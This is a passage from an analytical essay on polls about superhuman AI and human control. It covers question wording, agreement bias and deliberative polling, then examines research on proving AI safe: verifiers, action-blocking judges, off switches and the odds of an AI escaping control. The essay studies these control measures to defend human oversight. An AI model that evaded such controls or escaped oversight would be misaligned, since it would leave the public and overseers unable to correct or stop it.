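which is about 6 points before any allowance for weighting. An effect as large as the 13 points for the object, or the 30 or so for the options, would be easy to detect.

### What to ask instead

Ruth and Clare give the same answer to most of the questions that pollsters asked in 2026, or could reasonably do so.

| Choice | Ruth: under human control, about 2060 | Clare: never |
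|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | Too fast | Too fast |
| Slow AI development or stop it? | Slow it | Slow it, because she wants ordinary AI to improve |
| Slow down, or stop until safety can be evaluated? | Either | Either |
| Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for the benefits? | Either | Pause |
| Superhuman AI: never, or only after confirming control and safety? | After confirmation | Never |

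To tell the sisters' views apart, a pollster asking about pace would have to name the kind of AI and then ask where its development should end. The pollster could ask everyone who answers "too fast" to suppose that AI development slows to the speed they would like, and then ask which end state they want. The options might be AI that never exceeds skilled humans, superhuman AI that people can always overrule and switch off, and superhuman AI that makes the final decisions itself. People should also be able to say that later generations should choose, or that they don't know.

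The question would also need a date. Without one, people who want AI to stay below human level for the next twenty years and people who want that permanently could both truthfully pick the first of those options. Asking separately about 2035, 2060 and "ever" would show which of them want only a delay.

People who want a pause should say what would end it. Scientific agreement, a vote and a working off switch are different conditions, and people who name none may want a permanent stop. The pollster could ask those who choose controlled superhuman AI, as Ruth does, whether they would still want it if engineers could guarantee control for only the first ten years. The pollster could ask Clare whether she would still say "never" if independent scientists agreed that people could keep control of superhuman AI permanently. If she would then allow it, she wants a very long pause.

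## How firm the answers are

Many people who answer polls about superhuman AI probably haven't thought about where AI development should end, and some may first consider the question when a pollster asks it. An answer formed on the spot can still show how someone feels about AI, but it is a poor guide to what they would want after thinking about it.

### Two predictions that seem to clash

YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025, starting the day after the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Respondents rated how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future", and a majority rated each one likely (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025).

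| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can no longer control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
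| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

The first and fourth predictions are hard to combine. If 61% of people call one likely and 63% call the other likely, the share who call both likely is at least

$$61 + 63 - 100 = 24\%$$

If people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, the overlap would be 0.61 × 0.63, or about 38%, but the true overlap is probably larger.

Some of these people may have a consistent view, because humans could lose control of an AI that is no more intelligent than they are. A million copies of an AI as clever as a good engineer, working day and night, might be impossible to stop. In the prediction, humans lose control because AI becomes "so intellectually advanced", but that need not mean more intelligent than any human. Other respondents may think that real intelligence includes wisdom or feelings, which they expect machines will never have.

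People may also have used "likely" to express uncertainty. Nobody could consistently give a 60% chance to each of two predictions that can't both come true, but someone could give each a 40% chance and call both "somewhat likely". The "very likely" shares, 22% and 25%, fit this explanation because they are small enough that possibly nobody was confident of both predictions.

The question also had no "not sure" option. People often chose that option when the same survey offered it. For example, 49% were not sure how big a factor money had been in getting two baseball teams to the World Series. At least as many people are probably unsure about the long-term future of AI, and "somewhat likely" is a natural choice for someone with no idea.

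This charitable reading makes the answers more consistent but less informative. If "likely" can mean a 40% chance, the 63% doesn't show that most people expect humans to lose control of AI.

The difference between this poll and others about whether AI will surpass humans is harder to explain. Three weeks earlier, 67% of adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll thought that someone would develop superhuman AI. If the two samples had similar views, at least 28% of adults would say both that someone will develop it and that AI will probably never surpass human intelligence. In an April 2023 survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research group, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. A majority seems to agree with whichever prediction the pollster presents.

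### The pull of "yes"

Acquiescence bias, the habit of saying yes to survey questions, could produce this pattern. Hill and Roberts (2023) found in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* that it can distort estimates of how many people hold a belief. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. One possible cause is that people see the questionnaire as an authority and don't like to contradict it.

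YouGov measured the bias in Britain by giving random groups different questions about the war in Ukraine. When it asked whether people agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% did. When it asked whether they agreed or disagreed, 24% agreed. When people could choose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little".

A one-sided reason in the question had a larger effect. In another YouGov experiment, 38% agreed with leaving the European Convention on Human Rights when the statement added that this would give Britain better control of its borders, while 20% wanted to leave when the question gave no reason. About a quarter of Britons typically have no view on the convention, compared with about one in six on sending fighter jets to Ukraine, so the larger effect may be partly due to the subject. Superhuman AI is presumably at least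 as unfamiliar as the convention.

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, the same respondents rated a statement supporting government regulation to slow AI development and another opposing it, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). The Sentience Institute reports that 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second. These total 108%, so at least 8% agreed with both.

Suppose that a share $b$ agreed with both statements and a share $n$ agreed with neither. Since everyone else agreed with exactly one,

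$$b = 71 + 37 - 100 + n = 8 + n$$

If everyone agreed with at least one statement, 63% consistently supported slowing AI and 29% consistently opposed it. If 10% agreed with neither, 18% agreed with both, and the consistent shares fall to 53% and 19%. In both cases, supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one. Agreement bias inflates the 71%, but it can't account for the supporters' lead. The figures are approximate because AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, and their number may differ between statements.

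In the same set of questions, 63% agreed with the statement about banning AI smarter than humans. If the people who agreed with both statements about regulation also agreed with this one out of habit, the remaining support would be between 45% and 55%. The supplement therefore doesn't establish that a majority firmly supported a ban.

Agreement bias matters much less for two of the other main results. In September 2026, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, so a habit of saying yes would have lowered that figure. In the October 2025 poll, people chose between positions on superhuman AI, so they had no single statement to agree with.

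### Support for rules that pull apart

In another part of the October 2025 poll, respondents rated approaches to regulation one at a time, and many supported approaches that seem incompatible. Bryson Gillette reports that the three most popular were heavily regulated development, regulation "like pharmaceuticals" and regulation "like software". An immediate pause until safety is proven had 64% support and was not among them, so each of the three must have had at least 64%. At least 28% of adults therefore supported regulating AI both like pharmaceuticals and like software.

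A drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while most software companies can release a product without permission and fix it later. Respondents who had this difference in mind would see the two approaches as close to opposites, but more likely, many read both as "there should be rules" and agreed. Someone could also consistently want strict testing for an AI that treats patients and lighter rules for one that recommends films.

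Among people who scored low on the quiz about AI's abilities, 39% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the group's most popular approach and an immediate pause came second. One would expect this if some people who know little about the subject agree with most things.

But some people who said they work in AI or machine learning also gave contradictory answers. Their support for unrestricted development was even higher, at 52%, and their most popular approach was also heavily regulated development, so at least 4% of them must have supported both. The sample of 2,000 probably included few such workers, so the exact figures are unreliable.

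This suggests that the 64% who chose "never" or "only after confirming control and safety" are better evidence than the 64% who supported an immediate pause, because the first group had to reject other options. It doesn't show that the poll's headline figure is wrong.

### What wording does to support for a pause

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on developing some large AI systems. Pollsters then asked the public about a pause in different ways, and support ranged from 49% to 80% in the five polls that AI Impacts compares. The table includes the polls with the lowest and highest support, and a YouGov experiment that randomly assigned people to different wordings.

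| Poll in 2023 | What it asked about | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| Rethink Priorities | A pause, with arguments from both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov experiment | A six-month pause, with no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov experiment | The same, with the signatories' fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
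| YouGov experiment | The same, with the fears and critics' replies | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, first poll in April | The same, with the signatories' fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, highest result | A six-month pause | 80% | 19% | 81% |

Much of the range in support comes from people who did not take a side. In the poll with 80% support, the answers for and against add up to 99%, so almost no one was undecided. Among people who took a side, the range across AI Impacts' five polls shrinks from 31 points to about 15. Opposition was between 13% and 25% in every poll in the table. Different questions seem to move people between support and indecision more than between support and opposition.

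YouGov concluded that wording had little effect in its experiment, but that is probably too strong. The experiment divided 1,000 people among three wordings, and with about 333 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of more than 7 points between two groups. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of 5 points, though its results make it unlikely that mentioning the signatories' fears added 15 or 20 points.

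The same wording got 69% support in YouGov's first poll and 61% in the experiment, both in April. This drop is larger than any difference between the wordings. The first poll ran shortly after the letter came out, and the news may have raised support. The two polls also asked different questions beforehand, and the experiment surveyed only citizens.

Rethink Priorities found 51% support among 2,444 adults, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. It suggests that support was lower than in YouGov's polls because its wording was more neutral. It wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov wrote "more than 1,000", and it added that other leaders disagreed. But in YouGov's experiment, adding the critics' replies made almost no difference. The sample is at least as good an explanation. Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, whose users were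 nine points less likely than another sample to support a ban on sentient AI in 2024. Its 51% is also nine points below YouGov's result with arguments from both sides.

The way a poll defines AI can affect answers more than arguments do. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of people expected AI to do more good than harm. Only 9% did in a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". That description may have made people think of hostile machines, but the two polls also had different answer options.

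Polls can also appear to disagree because one offers a middle option and another doesn't. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* contrasts two US polls from 2025. Ipsos found people split 42% to 41% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, while Pew found 50% concerned and 10% excited. The other 40% in the Pew poll were in neither group, and someone concerned about AI can still think its benefits outweigh its costs.

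### Time to think

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is meant to show what people would think if they had time to study an issue. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, researchers survey a random sample and give the participants balanced information. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and take the survey again. Average opinions often change substantially, and on complex policies, people from opposing political sides can move closer together.

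Deliberative polls on AI in 2025 and 2026 covered more immediate questions than final control over superhuman AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado deliberated on a Colorado consumer protection law that deals with algorithms that make predictions and decisions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared the participants with control groups. The lab also runs a forum with AI companies, and the 2026 forum covered attitudes to AI agents. The University of Maryland's 2025 survey on autonomous weapons came closer to the question of human approval, and 74% still wanted a treaty banning such weapons after reading arguments on both sides.

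A much smaller study did cover superhuman AI. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why he thinks advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who had collected counterarguments beforehand, then questioned him about them for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

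*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who took the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Permanent disempowerment is close to a permanent loss of final control. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose by about 6 points.

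| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it the same | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The views of people who knew only a little about the arguments seem easy to change. About an hour of talk and discussion led most of them to raise their estimates and made the group considerably more confident. People who already knew the arguments mostly kept their original estimates. All four groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the less informed group moved more.

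The event was not a neutral test, though, because the main speaker was arguing for one side and is an author of the study. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and no comparison group heard a different speaker. Some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. An hour with someone who thinks superhuman AI will be safe might have moved the same newcomers in the opposite direction. The survey also had no question about whether people wanted superhuman AI banned, delayed or built under human control.

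### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

Campaign groups don't always report more support for caution than other pollsters do. The table compares the closest questions.

| Subject | Campaign group | Other pollster | Main difference in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing AI, 2023 | AI Policy Institute: 49% in favour | YouGov: 57% in favour | The institute asked about a legally enforced pause, YouGov about six months |
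| Slowing AI, 2023 | AI Policy Institute: 72% in favour | Public First: 33% in favour | Public First also offered "around the same pace" |
| Halting AI until it is safe, 2025 and 2026 | Future of Life Institute: 64% in favour | Quinnipiac: 30% in favour | Quinnipiac also offered slowing down |
| Human control, 2026 | AI Policy Institute: 82% for a conditional ban | AP-NORC: about 80% call control important | The institute asked about building smarter-than-human AI, AP-NORC about the government's aims |

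The institute is a campaign group, yet its figure on a pause is the lower one, so a sponsor's goals are not enough to predict a poll's result. The institute was not necessarily unusually fair, since its question was also the most demanding. AI Impacts warns that Public First and Rethink Priorities may have agendas too.

The two large gaps closely match differences in the answer options. In Public First's poll, 39% wanted AI development to continue at about the same pace, and 11% wanted it to speed up. Among people who wanted a change of pace, 75% preferred slowing down, compared with 86% in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Counting only these people narrows the gap between the headline results from 39 points to 11, which differences in samples and wording could explain.

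Sponsors may still influence the results, because they choose the answer options. A group that wants a high figure can leave out the middle option or ask about each policy separately, without using any false or loaded words. It can also choose which results to put in its press release. In all four comparisons, the answer options and the exact proposal are more useful than the sponsor's name for judging what a figure means.

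### Are these opinions at all?

These contradictions may lead some readers to dismiss the polls as non-opinions. Rethink Priorities warned that the topic was complicated and new to most people, and that researchers needed to check that they were measuring real attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions". The public also gave AI little thought in 2023. In its survey that year, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

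Contradictory answers don't prove that people have no opinion. People also contradict themselves about familiar dangers such as nuclear war, and few critics would conclude that Americans have no real opinion about that. In YouGov's April 2023 experiment, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but later in the same survey 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. The second danger is part of the first, so it should not have concerned more people.

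The results also vary much less than they would if people were answering at random. Around 60% opposed superhuman AI or supported banning it in several US polls between 2023 and 2026, and in a British one. The share expecting a loss of control is just as steady, at 63% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll and 61% in a differently worded poll of voters in September 2026. When YouGov changed the order and content of its questions in April 2023 to avoid priming people with fears about AI, the share concerned about AI ending the human race stayed at 46%.

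This agreement between polls is weaker evidence than it looks, because the polls may share faults. Most used online panels, and several asked whether people supported a ban without offering a conditional one. A bias in one such poll will probably skew the others by a similar amount. Dreksler and colleagues note that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that the field lacks good studies that track opinion over time.

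In the October 2025 poll, opposition rose with scores on a knowledge quiz, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from people who have never thought about AI. However, the quiz partly measured alarm about AI, and people who rated their own knowledge highly were less opposed. In YouGov's 2023 experiment, frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. So familiarity seems to help people make up their minds without leading them all to approve.

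The most plausible explanation is that many people form their answers on the spot, but from attitudes they already hold. If a company wanted to build a new type of chemical plant next to a village, a villager who had never heard of the process might say no within seconds, because she distrusts the company and knows the plant would be hard to remove. She would probably say no again the next year. But she would have no settled view on how far away the plant would have to be or which safety test would satisfy her, so she might agree with the first reasonable suggestion on either.

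People's caution about superhuman AI seems fairly stable, but their views on the kind of ban, the proof of safety required and the rules afterwards seem much less so. Pollsters could check this by asking the same people again after six months, without giving them new information in between. If most people who first chose "never" switched to "only after confirming control and safety", and about as many switched the other way, the totals would stay about the same even though few people had a firm preference between the two.

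## Which long-run arrangement the answers support

Many people may have no firm preference between a permanent ban on superhuman AI and a conditional one, but their answers can still rule out some long-run arrangements. Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities, and the example of the power grid shows how they differ.

Under a permanent ban, nobody ever builds superhuman AI, and people run the grid with less capable machines. If superhuman AI is a tool, it can plan the grid's work but acts only on human orders. Under a human veto, the AI runs the grid and much of the rest of life by itself, and people step in only to reverse a decision or switch the AI off. Under shared authority, some decisions need both the AI's agreement and people's, and neither side can dismiss the other. In the last arrangement, the AI has the final say on everything, and people can only advise it. Humans keep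 final control in the first three arrangements but not in the last two.

*AI Principles* (2026) is the poll that comes closest to asking about final control. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, and 83% agreed that "humanity must remain in control of AI" and that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to it, while 4% disagreed. In the table, "yes" means that someone who wants the arrangement could give that answer without contradicting themselves.

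| Answer | Share | Permanent ban | Tool | Human veto | Shared authority | AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 64% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Companies should not build superintelligent AI (September 2026) | 58% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never develop superhuman AI (October 2025) | 30% | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Develop it only after confirming control and safety (October 2025) | 34% | no | yes | yes | only later | only later |
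| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch (June 2026) | 86% | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Humanity must remain in control of AI (February 2026) | 83% | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

"Only later" means the answer fits if people first keep control and then hand it over. Someone who opposes companies building superintelligence could want any of the five arrangements, even one in which an AI governs, because a public laboratory might build that AI.

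If people answered consistently, at most 17% of likely voters want shared authority or an AI with the final say. The true figure could be higher, because respondents only had to agree with a statement, and it appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". But the same poll asked people to choose between AI under human control and AI that runs "with more independence because speed and scale matter". On that question, 77% chose human control and 11% chose independence, a result that agreement bias can't explain.

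None of the answers in the table distinguishes support for a tool from support for a veto. One item in *AI Principles* might. In that item, 85% agreed that people should have both the right and the ability to "understand, guide, limit, and override" AI systems. Under a veto, people can override an AI that runs the grid, but they may be unable to understand what it is doing. If the 85% meant all four verbs literally, they would reject a veto over an AI that nobody can understand, but most of them probably didn't read the list that closely.

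Pollsters have asked the least about shared authority. In the February poll, 70% agreed that AI must not be granted legal personhood and 13% disagreed, which counts against giving an AI a formal share of power. An AI could still hold authority in practice without legal personhood if no government dared to go against its advice.

The Future of Life Institute once asked people directly who should be in control if superintelligence arrived. Its *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), connected with Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, also asked whether they wanted superintelligence and which of 12 possible futures they preferred. The institute published the first 14,866 people's answers as charts, without percentages in the text. Exact figures would be a poor measure of public opinion anyway, because anyone could take part and many participants were presumably interested in the book. But the questions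 were better than most later ones, and a pollster could put them to a random sample.

### An argument for lasting human control

The table seems to favour the view that the public wants humans to stay in control for good. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. Most people reject superhuman AI as things stand.
2. They reject it because they want humans to have the last word.
3. They would still want this if someone proved superhuman AI safe.
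4. By "humans" they mean people at large, not whoever owns the AI.

The argument needs all four. If people want control only until AI is safe, for example, they don't want it to last.

### Most oppose it, and half would accept it

The October 2025 poll supports the first premise, but its answers can be added up in more than one way.

| What the answers show | Groups counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
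| Oppose superhuman AI as things stand | Never (30%), after confirmation (34%) | 64% |
| Would accept it on some terms | After confirmation (34%), bought in (16%) | 50% |
| Have not ruled it out | The same, plus ambiguous (16%) | 66% |

"Most Americans oppose superhuman AI" and "at least half of Americans would accept it on some terms" are both fair summaries, because the 34% who want confirmation first belong to both groups. A campaigner for a ban and a lobbyist for an AI company can each cite them as support. The "at least" allows for people with ambiguous positions, some of whom would presumably accept superhuman AI too, but sampling error could put the true share slightly below half.

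By the same sums, 57% would accept expert-level AI on some terms and 79% have not ruled it out. Superhuman AI is less welcome, but the people who have not ruled it out still outnumber those who have by about two to one.

One objection to the first premise is that people may be rejecting a lack of rules more than superhuman AI itself. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes two questions from June 2026 about banning AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% the alternative. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, including some to stop AI evading human control, 21% chose the ban and 66% the safety measures.

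The same people answered both questions, so at least 42% of likely voters preferred a ban in the first case but not in the second. The AI Policy Institute concludes that people supported the ban mostly because they didn't want to leave AI unregulated. That seems right for this ban, which would have stopped ordinary AI from improving. Someone like Clare, who wants better translation but never wants superhuman AI, would have had good reason to choose the safety measures. The premise still holds if "as things stand" means a world with few binding rules, but it doesn't show that most people would reject superhuman AI under strict rules.

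### Control for its own sake, or as protection?

Suppose a town has the right to dismiss its water company. If the townspeople want this right only because the company might poison the water, they value control as protection. If they would keep the right even after a century of perfect water, because they think a town should run its own affairs, they value it for its own sake.

People seem to care more about control than about a ban. In *AI Principles*, 67% strongly agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, while 45% strongly agreed with a prohibition on superintelligence worded much like the Statement on Superintelligence. At least 22% of respondents therefore strongly agreed with human control but not with the prohibition. Some of them may have been less sure what "superintelligence" meant.

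But this doesn't show why people want humans to keep control. In October 2025, 66% of respondents rated loss of control as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of human extinction. They may want humans to keep final control mainly because they don't want to die. If so, they are like townspeople who worry about poison, and the second premise is true only in a weak sense.

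Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. One of the measures would require companies to have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. People who support that measure without worrying about catastrophe must have some other reason.

They could still want it as protection, just as people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire. The other measures included stronger export controls on AI chips and more say for citizens over data centres. Worry made no difference to support for these either, so people may have been approving anything that sounded sensible.

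Better evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025), which compared the value priorities of 75 language models with those of human respondents. When people judged how an AI should ideally function, they gave agency a low priority. The paper interprets this to mean that people want AI to serve human goals capably and reliably, without much self-direction. That preference fits a tool better than an AI that runs most things subject to a human veto.

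Fear of a malfunction doesn't easily explain why people rated agency low in an ideal AI. But the paper calls the pattern only "suggestive" and recommends repeating the work with less extreme definitions. People may also have rated agency low because they were thinking of a chatbot, which needs little agency.

Both motives are probably common, and many people have probably never had to separate them. As long as AI is dangerous, people have reason to keep control whether they value it for itself or as protection, so the difference would matter only once AI was safe.

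### Would the wish for control outlast proof of safety?

Whether people would still want control after a proof depends on what it proved. If it proved that people can always overrule the AI, they would have the control they asked for and no reason to stop wanting it. Only a proof that the AI will never do harm, even though nobody can overrule it, would test whether people want control for its own sake.

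One option in the October 2025 poll was about confirming that superhuman AI "can be controlled and made safe", which combines control and safety. The 34% who chose it could still disagree about whether to accept a perfectly safe AI that humans could not remove.

In *AI Principles*, 72% agreed and 7% disagreed that developing AI must not close off most of the choices open to later generations or "irreversibly reduce our agency over our future". Permanently giving an AI the final say would reduce that agency, however kind the AI was, so this is the most direct evidence that people want control to last. But the item didn't mention what people might get in return, and nearly everyone dislikes losing options when keeping them has no downside. On the medical scan question, most people wanted a human involved even though the AI was proven more accurate, but they could have wanted this for accuracy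 rather than control.

The wish for control might also fade without any proof. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that AI can change the values by which people judge it, and that everyday contact with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let them act on their own. Someone born in 2050 may find leaving the power grid to an AI as natural as people today find riding a lift without an operator.

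Younger voters seem a little less attached to human control, though most still favor it. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 74% of voters under 35 wanted a guaranteed off switch, compared with 86% of all voters. If younger voters keep their views as they age, support will decline slowly as they replace older voters. But they could also become more cautious with age, and one poll can't show which will happen.

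### Three ways to mean "only once proven"

A person who wants superhuman AI only after it is proven safe may be politely saying no, setting a real condition, or leaving the decision to experts. How they would respond to such a proof depends heavily on which of these they meant.

| Reading | What the person means | What happens if a proof arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A polite no | "I don't want it, but I'd rather not sound extreme" | She finds a fault in the proof or asks for another one |
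| A real condition | "I'd want it if it were safe" | She accepts superhuman AI |
| Trust in experts | "I can't judge this, so scientists should" | She accepts it if the experts she trusts agree, and may change her mind if they do |

Let $r$ be the share of the 34% who would accept the proof, and $q$ the share of the ambiguous 16% who would. If nobody else changes their mind, total support for superhuman AI would be

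$$16 + 34r + 16q$$

percent. If every conditional answer is a polite no and the ambiguous don't move, support stays at 16%. If every one is a real condition, it rises to 50%. So a proof that convinced everyone who had asked for one would still not produce a clear majority unless some of the ambiguous came round too. If half of them did, more than about 76% of the conditional group would have to accept the proof for support to pass 50%.

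Setting a condition as a polite no is probably the least common of the three. Respondents could have chosen "never" from the same list, and they answered online, with no interviewer to impress. In the June 2026 poll, only 21% preferred a temporary ban when they could have safety measures instead, which is hard to explain if most people who set conditions secretly wanted a permanent ban. But someone can sincerely set a condition because she assumes nobody will ever meet it. If somebody met it, she might be dismayed and look for a reason to doubt the result.

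Trust in experts fits the October 2025 poll fairly well. The Future of Life Institute reports that 69% of respondents would most trust either international bodies or AI researchers at universities or non-profits for guidance on AI safety. Few people could check a mathematical proof about superhuman AI, so even those with a real condition would have to rely on someone else to check it.

However, Bryson Gillette found that one in five adults trust nobody on AI safety, and that this was most common among people not bought in to superhuman AI. A proof would need to convince these people. Many of them may be among the 30% who said "never", in which case distrust would matter less for the conditional group, but the report doesn't separate the two groups.

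If trust in experts is the main reason, a company's announcement that its system was safe would change few minds, while one from an international panel might change many. Support could also collapse within weeks if respected scientists found a mistake, so such support would be a poor basis for an arrangement that nobody could reverse.

### Could anyone prove it?

Researchers disagree about whether a proof is possible, partly because they mean different things by "proof". Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, an early version of a 2021 journal paper) that no general test can tell whether a program will harm people. They start from Alan Turing's result that no program can always work out whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

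No test can determine, for every program, whether it will do harm. If such a test existed, it could also determine whether any given program ever stops. We could write a second program that runs the first in isolation and does something harmful if and only if the first stops, then test the second program for harm. Turing showed that no test can determine whether a program stops for every program.

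This argument rules out a test that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular program. Engineers already prove properties of some software, such as systems that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, but think such methods are useless for superintelligence, because a superintelligence would need to be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world.

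*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the impossibility result but argues that developers who can't check an arbitrary AI can still build a safe one, and should do so from parts they have already proved safe. One way is to add a judge, a program that checks every action the AI proposes and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. On the power grid, the judge could block any command that would cut off a hospital and leave the current settings in place.

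The AI must also be guaranteed to finish each calculation, or the judge will have nothing to inspect. An AI agent working in a loop might never finish, so Melo and colleagues suggest forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the harder problem. It is fairly easy to turn "Never cut off a hospital" into code, but harder to do the same for "Never leave people unable to overrule you."

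A larger research programme, called "guaranteed safe AI", tries to prove safety relative to a description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The result could be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

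The guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Suppose the specification for the grid requires that engineers always be able to restore manual control within an hour. A verifier might prove that the AI never interferes with the manual controls. But if engineers forget how to use those controls after twenty years without practice, and the model omits this, people will have lost final control even though the proof is correct.

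Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by proposing to approve an AI for a limited period. At the end of that period, the AI shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. Such a check might reveal that engineers had forgotten how to run the grid. Repeated approval is much closer to lasting control than a single test before launch, provided society can still manage when the AI fails.

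Critics think building the world model is infeasible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even if they did, nobody could collect data accurate enough for strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would in effect need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI that is better at finding proofs wouldn't remove this objection, because it would still lack a description of the world to prove things about.

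*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the programme against both, but it did not settle the matter. One commenter on that defence called the hope of verifying any non-trivial safety property "risible", and added that monitoring a running AI would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The last point seems wrong, because Dalrymple and colleagues want monitoring in case the world model is inaccurate, which monitoring could reveal before anyone gets hurt.

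*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the limits more precise. It argues that no verifier can be infallible, complete (able to give an answer for every system) and tractable (able to finish in a reasonable time) at once. A regulator could give up completeness and refuse permission for any system that was too hard to check, but it's unclear whether anything simple enough to pass would still be superhuman.

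Großmann agrees that the impossibility results don't rule out proofs about restricted systems. But he objects to the idea of stopping AI development "until" someone has solved the problem, as if safety were something to establish once. People's values change, and AI systems that are safe separately can cause harm together, so he thinks safety needs continuous work. If he is right, the condition "only after confirming" would never be fully met.

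Some supporters of a conditional ban expect a long wait. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". It would prohibit training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ calculations, but people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo some benefits. The treaty would also stop AI that is well short of superintelligence if that AI could automate AI research, which goes further than the option that 34% chose in October 2025.

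Tegmark's licensing proposal asks for less than certainty. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he would require only numerical limits on the risk from human-level AI. This is a more realistic standard, but someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the chance of losing control is $p$ per decade and stays the same, the chance of losing it at some point in $n$ decades is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

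Dalrymple and colleagues report that engineers reduced the failure rate of bridges from about 25% per decade in the 1870s to less than 0.4%. If a superhuman AI had a 0.4% chance of escaping control each decade, the risk would be about 4% over a century and nearly 8% over two. Unlike a bridge failure, the loss of control might be impossible to repair.

The October 2025 poll didn't mention any level of risk. Some of the 34% might accept a 4% risk over a century in exchange for cures, while others might insist on zero. Since no proof about the real world can establish zero risk, a conditional ban that required it would be permanent, even though its supporters never asked for a permanent ban.

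### Whose control?

An off switch would give some humans final control over AI, but not necessarily the public. The AI Policy Institute asked about a guaranteed off switch without specifying who would hold it or how it would work. Its report describes three possibilities: a government restricting access to the chips that AI runs on, a company withdrawing access to its model, or someone cutting the power to a data centre. The 86% who want a switch could be picturing any of these. If a single company held the only switch, nearly everyone would have no control over it.

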